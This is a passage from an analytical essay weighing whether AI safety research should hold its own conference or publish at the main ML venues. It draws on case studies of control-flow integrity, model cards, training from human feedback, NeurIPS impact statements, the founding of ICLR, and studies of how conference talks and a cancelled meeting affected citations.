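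Attendance surveys could help settle this, but organisers of AI safety events in 2025 and 2026 seem to have published little beyond headcounts. Tamirisa and Bharathi gave only expected and past attendance for their social at ICLR. IASEAI's second conference was larger than its first, but that could have happened whether or not most of the first attendees returned. Chai and Freeman recommend that organisers combine attendance lists with publication records to see what people do after a conference. IASEAI could start by checking how many people on its 2025 list first published on safety after attending.

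## Which choice changes the parent field more?

A new field can change its parent field without winning over many of the parent field's researchers. They may adopt one of its tools, their conference organisers may rewrite the rules in response to it, or, occasionally, its own conference may become as important as the older ones. Tools have spread from both dedicated conferences and the main ML ones, usually because large companies had a use for them. Rules are harder to change from outside because someone on the parent field's committees has to agree.

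### From a security conference to the processor

Many attacks on software work by redirecting a running program. Programs often look up in memory where to go next, so an attacker who can overwrite the stored address can send the program to the wrong code. In *Control-Flow Integrity*, Abadi, Budiu and colleagues (2005) proposed checking these jumps against a map of the routes that the program's code allows. They presented the idea at CCS, one of security's "big four" conferences, and argued that it was already practical for existing software.

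The natural place for such checks is the compiler, which turns source code into machine instructions. But in 2014, Tice, Roeder and colleagues reported in *Enforcing Forward-Edge Control-Flow Integrity in GCC & LLVM* that mainstream compilers had yet to adopt a practical version. Research prototypes often required developers to recompile a whole program after changing one file, or restricted which libraries it could load while running. Few companies would accept these limitations for a large product such as a web browser.

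Tice and colleagues built versions without these restrictions into GCC and LLVM, two widely used compilers. In benchmark tests, the checks slowed programs by 1% to 8.7%. The team had also narrowed the problem by protecting only the jumps into functions, because other defences already covered the jumps back out, and by trusting the compiler instead of verifying the finished program independently.

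Intel later put a form of the technique into its processors. Each time a program calls a function, the processor saves a second copy of the return address in a shadow stack, an area that ordinary instructions can't overwrite. When the function ends, the processor compares the two copies and raises an error if they differ. In *Security Analysis of Processor Instruction Set Architecture for Enforcing Control-Flow Integrity* (2019), the Intel engineers Shanbhogue, Gupta and Sahita describe this as an instruction set extension to implement control-flow integrity. Intel published the specification in 2016 and in June 2020 announced the first processors to include it, according to Garrison (2020), in *Intel CET Answers Call to Protect Against Common Malware Threats*.

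The technique therefore took about nine years to get from the conference to production compilers and about fifteen to reach processors. It is still spreading. *KCFI Comes to GCC* (Cook, 2026) describes a version for the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. The compiler Clang has had it since 2022, but in July 2026 Cook was on the fourteenth version of his proposal to add it to GCC, another compiler. He had trouble getting anyone to review the whole proposal because it touches every stage of the compiler and most reviewers know only one or two.

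This case shows that a field can publish at its own conference and still change how the rest of computing works, but it is weaker evidence that the conference helped. Two of the 2005 paper's four authors worked at Microsoft Research. One of them, Úlfar Erlingsson, had moved to Google by 2014 and co-authored the compiler paper, along with five other Google employees. The idea might also have spread through these researchers and their employers if they had published it elsewhere. Nor was it confined to academia at the start. *Control-flow integrity*, a page on the personal security site isopenbsdsecu.re, points to a mention of it in a 2003 document from PaX, a project to harden Linux.

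### Model cards, and the parts people left out

Fairness research offers an example of faster change. In January 2019 Margaret Mitchell, Timnit Gebru and seven others, most of them at Google, presented model cards at the second FAT* conference. A model card is a short document published with a trained model that describes what the model is for, how well it works and where it fails. They asked developers to report results separately for different groups of people, such as men and women or people with lighter and darker skin. A model that is 95% accurate overall can be much less accurate for a small group.

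Hugging Face, the main public library of AI models, made the model card its standard form of documentation, and Mitchell joined the company in 2021. In *What's documented in AI?*, Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024) examined all 74,970 models there as of October 2022. Developers had written cards for 32,111 of them (43%), and those models accounted for 90.5% of downloads.

Liang and colleagues then used keywords to find out which sections each card contained.

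| Section | All cards | Cards of the 100 most downloaded models |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
| Citation | 14.4% | 67% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |

Only about 7% of the models on the site therefore had a card with a section on limitations. Developers who reported test results tended to give overall scores, without the comparison between groups that the card's inventors had wanted. Most developers seem to have used the card as technical notes. Fairness researchers changed what developers publish, but had much less effect on whether developers check for unequal treatment.

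The cards weren't improving on their own either. The shares with sections on evaluation, limitations and citation were falling. The exceptions were the training section, which a rising share of cards included, and the environmental section. Of the 639 cards with an environmental section, 542 contained text filled in by an automatic model-building tool. This suggests that the designers of such tools can spread a practice among people who would never read a FAccT paper, though automatically generated text may not reflect any thought about the environment.

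Liang and colleagues also tested whether developers benefit from writing a card. One of them, a Hugging Face employee, wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had short ones or none. The team compared these models' downloads in the three weeks before and after the change with those of 92 similar models, and found a moderate increase. If that result holds up, developers have a selfish reason to write cards, which may persuade more of them than an appeal to fairness. But three weeks is a short time, and popular models with short or missing cards aren't typical.

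A more recent paper, *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025), examined 100 Hugging Face cards of various kinds. Over 90% covered evaluation metrics, about 60% covered uses for which the model is unsuitable, and only about 20% mentioned interpretability. The higher figure for evaluation could reflect real progress, but the sample is small and the categories differ from those in the earlier check, so the two sets of percentages aren't directly comparable.

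### How training from human feedback became standard

AI safety's best-known contribution to ordinary machine learning came from a paper in the main programme of NIPS in 2017. Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind wanted to train systems to do things that are hard to specify in a formula. They showed people pairs of short videos of a system's behaviour and asked which was better. They trained a second model to predict these choices, then used its scores to train the system. With about 900 comparisons, they taught a simulated robot to do a backflip.

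Over the next few years, OpenAI's researchers applied the method to language, first to continue text in a chosen style and then to write summaries. They then used it to train language models to follow instructions. In January 2022 OpenAI made the resulting models the default for its paying customers, and in November it released ChatGPT, trained in much the same way. Other companies quickly adopted the method for their own chatbots.

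Supporters of integration can claim this as a success, since machine learning researchers came across the idea at their own conference, and it used methods they already knew. But the order of events suggests that products mattered more. OpenAI's customers were using the instruction-following models months before the paper about them appeared at NeurIPS 2022. Also, researchers at two of the companies best placed to use the idea wrote the 2017 paper, and they didn't need a conference to reach their colleagues.

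A fairer test would compare this paper with safety papers from the same conferences whose authors didn't work for such a company. If those papers had little effect on ordinary practice, safety researchers might gain more influence by working with the companies than by worrying about venues. Control-flow integrity and model cards support this idea, since researchers at large companies helped to invent both.

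Companies also choose which parts of an idea to adopt. Christiano and his colleagues hoped that learning from people's judgements would keep more capable systems doing what people want. Companies used the method because customers liked the results, and they could do so without sharing the researchers' concerns about future systems, much as developers adopted model cards without the comparison between groups.

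### Changing the rules at NeurIPS

In 2020 NeurIPS required every paper to include a statement of its broader impact, covering ethical questions and possible effects on society. The idea had come from outside machine learning conferences. In March 2018 a group of computer scientists led by Brent Hecht, writing for the ACM's Future of Computing Academy, had proposed that reviewers expect authors to discuss the harm their work could do as well as the benefits. They wanted reviewers to reject papers for failing to disclose harmful effects, but not for having them.

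NeurIPS applied the rule less strictly than that. Every author had to write a statement, but those with theoretical papers could say they foresaw no consequences for society, and a weak statement was not by itself a reason for rejection.

Priyanka Nanayakkara, Jessica Hullman and Nicholas Diakopoulos soon studied a sample of the 2020 statements and found that authors varied in how specific they were, how much uncertainty they admitted and whether they described good or bad consequences. The subjects ranged from bias and privacy to jobs and the environment. Such a study can show what authors were willing to write. To find out whether the rule changed anyone's research, someone would have to ask authors what they had altered or abandoned because of it.

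NeurIPS dropped the compulsory statement after one year and in 2021 introduced a checklist, which also covers matters such as whether other researchers could reproduce the results. One question is whether the paper discusses possible harm to society, and authors may answer "no" if they explain why. The checklist has lasted longer than the statement, and in 2025 the organisers still rejected papers without one.

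This change is hard to credit to either kind of venue. FAccT was two years old when NeurIPS introduced the statement and may have made the subject more respectable, but the proposal came from neither conference. The people who wrote the checklist are easier to identify. One of the four NeurIPS programme chairs in 2021 was Jennifer Wortman Vaughan, who studies fairness and transparency at Microsoft Research. A field that withdrew entirely to its own conference would have no researchers among the mainstream conference's programme chairs.

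Fairness researchers had their own conference, FAccT, but still helped to run NeurIPS. The practical risk is that a dedicated conference takes senior people's time away from the mainstream one. Someone who chairs a FAccT track this year probably won't also chair a NeurIPS committee, and a small field may have only a dozen people with enough standing to do either.

There is less evidence that AI safety researchers have changed the parent field. Their share of papers at the main ML conferences has risen to about 8%, but no rule there is as clearly connected with their concerns as the 2020 statement was with fairness. This could change, because a larger share of papers brings more reviewers and eventually more area chairs.

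### A new conference that joined the old ones

ICLR is now one of the three main ML conferences, but it began as a specialist meeting. Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun founded it in 2013 for representation learning, the study of how systems can learn useful features from raw data. Earlier systems often relied on features designed by hand, such as rules for finding edges in a picture. The new methods mostly used deep learning, which means neural networks with many layers.

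ICLR's founders said that people who worked on these methods were scattered across computer vision, speech, language and machine learning, and had no shared place to meet. Fairness researchers gave a similar reason five years later. LeCun had also argued for a more open way of reviewing papers, so ICLR posted submissions publicly and let anyone comment on them, which existing conferences did not offer.

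Exclusion from mainstream conferences doesn't seem to have been the main problem for deep learning. The field had advantages that few new fields have when they start a conference. The paper on recognising objects in photographs that convinced many researchers of deep learning's power appeared at NIPS in December 2012, a few months before ICLR first met. ICLR's two founders were already prominent in machine learning, and companies were starting to hire their students.

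By 2026 ICLR was accepting about 5,400 papers a year, roughly as many as NeurIPS had accepted the year before. But NeurIPS and ICML have also grown greatly, largely by publishing deep learning papers, so ICLR didn't grow by taking their papers or readers. The methods ICLR was founded to promote came to dominate all three conferences, and they probably would have done so without ICLR.

ICLR may have had more influence on procedure. It was an early user of OpenReview, a website for submitting and discussing papers, and NeurIPS moved its reviewing there in 2021. ICLR's founders tested an unusual way of reviewing while the conference was small, when a failure would have affected few people. Organisers of a new safety conference could do the same, and the Alignment Journal is already testing reviewer abstracts.

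The founders of a safety conference should be careful about using ICLR as a model, because deep learning researchers had methods that produced better results on problems the rest of machine learning already cared about. Companies want some products of safety research, such as safeguards for chatbots, but they have less use for a theory of why a system might deceive its developers.

### Does seeing a talk spread its ideas?

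People who favour the main ML conferences assume that other researchers will pick up a field's ideas if they attend the same conference. This is difficult to test, because people choose talks that already interest them and might have cited the papers without attending. Teplitskiy, Park and colleagues (2022) used scheduling conflicts to address this problem in *Intentional and serendipitous diffusion of ideas*.

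The data came from Confer, an app that attendees at 25 computer science conferences used to mark the papers they liked and build a timetable. Someone who marked two papers with talks at the same time could attend only one of the talks. Someone else might have marked only one of those papers and been free to attend its talk. Both people could read both papers online, so a difference in later citations should reflect the chance to see the talk.

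The study estimated the effect with this equation:

Yᵢⱼ = τ / (cᵢⱼ + 1) + Pᵢ + Uⱼ + εᵢⱼ

Y is 1 if person *j* later cited paper *i* and 0 otherwise, and *c* is the number of other marked talks at the same time. P and U account for differences in how often papers are cited and how often people cite, and ε covers everything else. The effect is τ when there is no conflict, because the person has the full chance to see the talk, and τ/2 when there is one.

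Within two years, people cited 2.4% of the papers they had marked if they hadn't seen the talk. Having a free slot to attend the talk raised that rate by 1.5 percentage points, or about 60%. The citation rate also rose, from 0.4% to 0.9%, for papers they hadn't marked that were in the same session as one they had. Teplitskiy and colleagues estimate that 30.5% of the citations the talks produced came from such accidental discoveries.

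For a new field, it matters most whether talks reach people who work on something else. The study measured how similar each paper was to the attendee's earlier work and divided the paper-attendee pairs into four equal groups by similarity.

| Similarity to the attendee's work | Added chance of citing a marked paper | Added chance of citing an unmarked paper in the same session |
|---|---|---|
| Most similar quarter | 2.7 points | 1.9 points |
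| Second quarter | 1.8 points | 0.5 points |
| Third quarter | 0.4 points | 0.2 points |
| Least similar quarter | 1.0 points | −0.1 points |

Only the two estimates in the first row and the 1.8-point estimate in the second are statistically significant at the 5% level. There is clear evidence that seeing a talk helps people discover work close to their own, but no firm evidence that it helps them discover distant work. Most of the data come from two conferences on how people use computers, where even the least similar papers may have had more in common than an alignment proof and a paper on image compression.

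This weakens the simplest argument for staying. A paper on attacking chatbots may well influence other machine learning researchers at NeurIPS, because many of them study the same models with similar methods. Conceptual safety work probably benefits much less from being presented there, so researchers would lose little by taking it to a dedicated conference, where more of the audience works on something similar.

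Attendees in the study discovered unmarked papers partly because it is awkward to walk out between two talks. At the main ML conferences, most authors present posters, which visitors can walk past. Accidental discovery may therefore be rarer there, unless organisers schedule safety talks in the same sessions as talks on other subjects.

### What a cancelled conference showed

Another test comes from 2012, when a hurricane forced the American Political Science Association to cancel its annual meeting in New Orleans less than 48 hours before it was due to start. About 3,000 papers were already on the programme. *The Role of Conferences on the Pathway to Academic Impact* (de Leon and McQuillin, 2020) compared what happened to those papers and to papers from earlier years.

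The 2012 papers might have done worse for other reasons, such as having had less time to collect citations. The study therefore used as a comparison a second large political science meeting, in the Midwest, that went ahead every year. It measured how far the cancelled meeting's papers fell behind papers from its earlier years, then subtracted the equivalent change at the Midwest meeting. The full data covered 29,142 papers from 2009 to 2012.

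After four years, 14.5% of the 2012 papers had at least one citation. The cancellation had lowered that figure by an estimated 5.7 percentage points, so holding the meeting would have increased a paper's chance of being cited by about 39%. The estimates were larger when de Leon and McQuillin compared different papers by the same author. When they restricted the two-year comparison to closely matched papers, the effect was statistically significant only if they also compared papers by the same author.

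They then asked who would have cited the missing papers. The cancellation reduced citations from people who would have attended and from everyone else by similar proportions. If conferences worked mainly by advertising, most of the lost citations should have come from the would-be attendees. The similar drop suggests that presenting a draft helps authors improve and finish it, so that more people find it useful later. Authors with little or moderate experience benefited most clearly. Well-known authors seemed to benefit from advertising, through extra citations from other people in their session.

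Authors could get most of that help at a dedicated conference or a good workshop, where the audience might give more useful comments. The main ML conferences offer less of it because they accept finished papers.

In related work with the same data, the cancellation also made people who would have attended 16% less likely to write a paper with another participant later. New partnerships formed more often within existing groups. A shared conference may therefore help connect a new field with its parent, but this evidence comes from political scientists at one meeting, who have more in common than fairness researchers and chip designers do.

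### Whether fairness papers left machine learning

A dedicated conference could reduce a field's influence by taking its best papers away from the parent field's conferences. FAccT accepted 41 papers in 2019, when the main ML conferences accepted 2,701. If about 60% of the FAccT papers were technical, the share over its first four years, the main ML conferences lost at most about 25 papers that might have suited them, or less than 1% of their programmes.

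The loss could still have been large for fairness as a subject. The same conferences accepted only nine safety papers in 2019, so 25 papers can determine whether a topic is noticed. But the upper limit assumes that the main ML conferences would have accepted all 25, and some authors may have written their papers only because FAccT existed.

The evidence on where authors publish suggests that fairness researchers kept using both separate and mainstream venues, but it can't show what would have happened without FAccT.

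To find out whether FAccT drew fairness papers away from the main ML conferences, researchers would have to compare the years before and after it first met in 2018. The count of papers at the main conferences includes a class for ethics and fairness, but it starts in 2019. Its instructions to the language model are public, so researchers could apply them to papers from 2014 to 2018. They would also need to compare fairness with another subject, because interest in fairness was rising anyway. Privacy might serve, because it was also growing but its machine learning researchers did not found a conference like FAccT at that time. If fairness and privacy papers grew at the same rate before 2018, but fairness papers grew more slowly afterwards, FAccT probably drew some of them away.

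Counting papers would still leave out part of the effect. A fairness researcher might send a routine result to ICML and save a more ambitious argument for FAccT, where reviewers are more likely to accept it. The number of fairness papers at ICML would stay the same, but machine learning researchers would see less of what the field considers important. Citations from ordinary machine learning papers to fairness papers at each venue would measure this better, if someone first matched the fairness papers by topic and by how well known their authors were.
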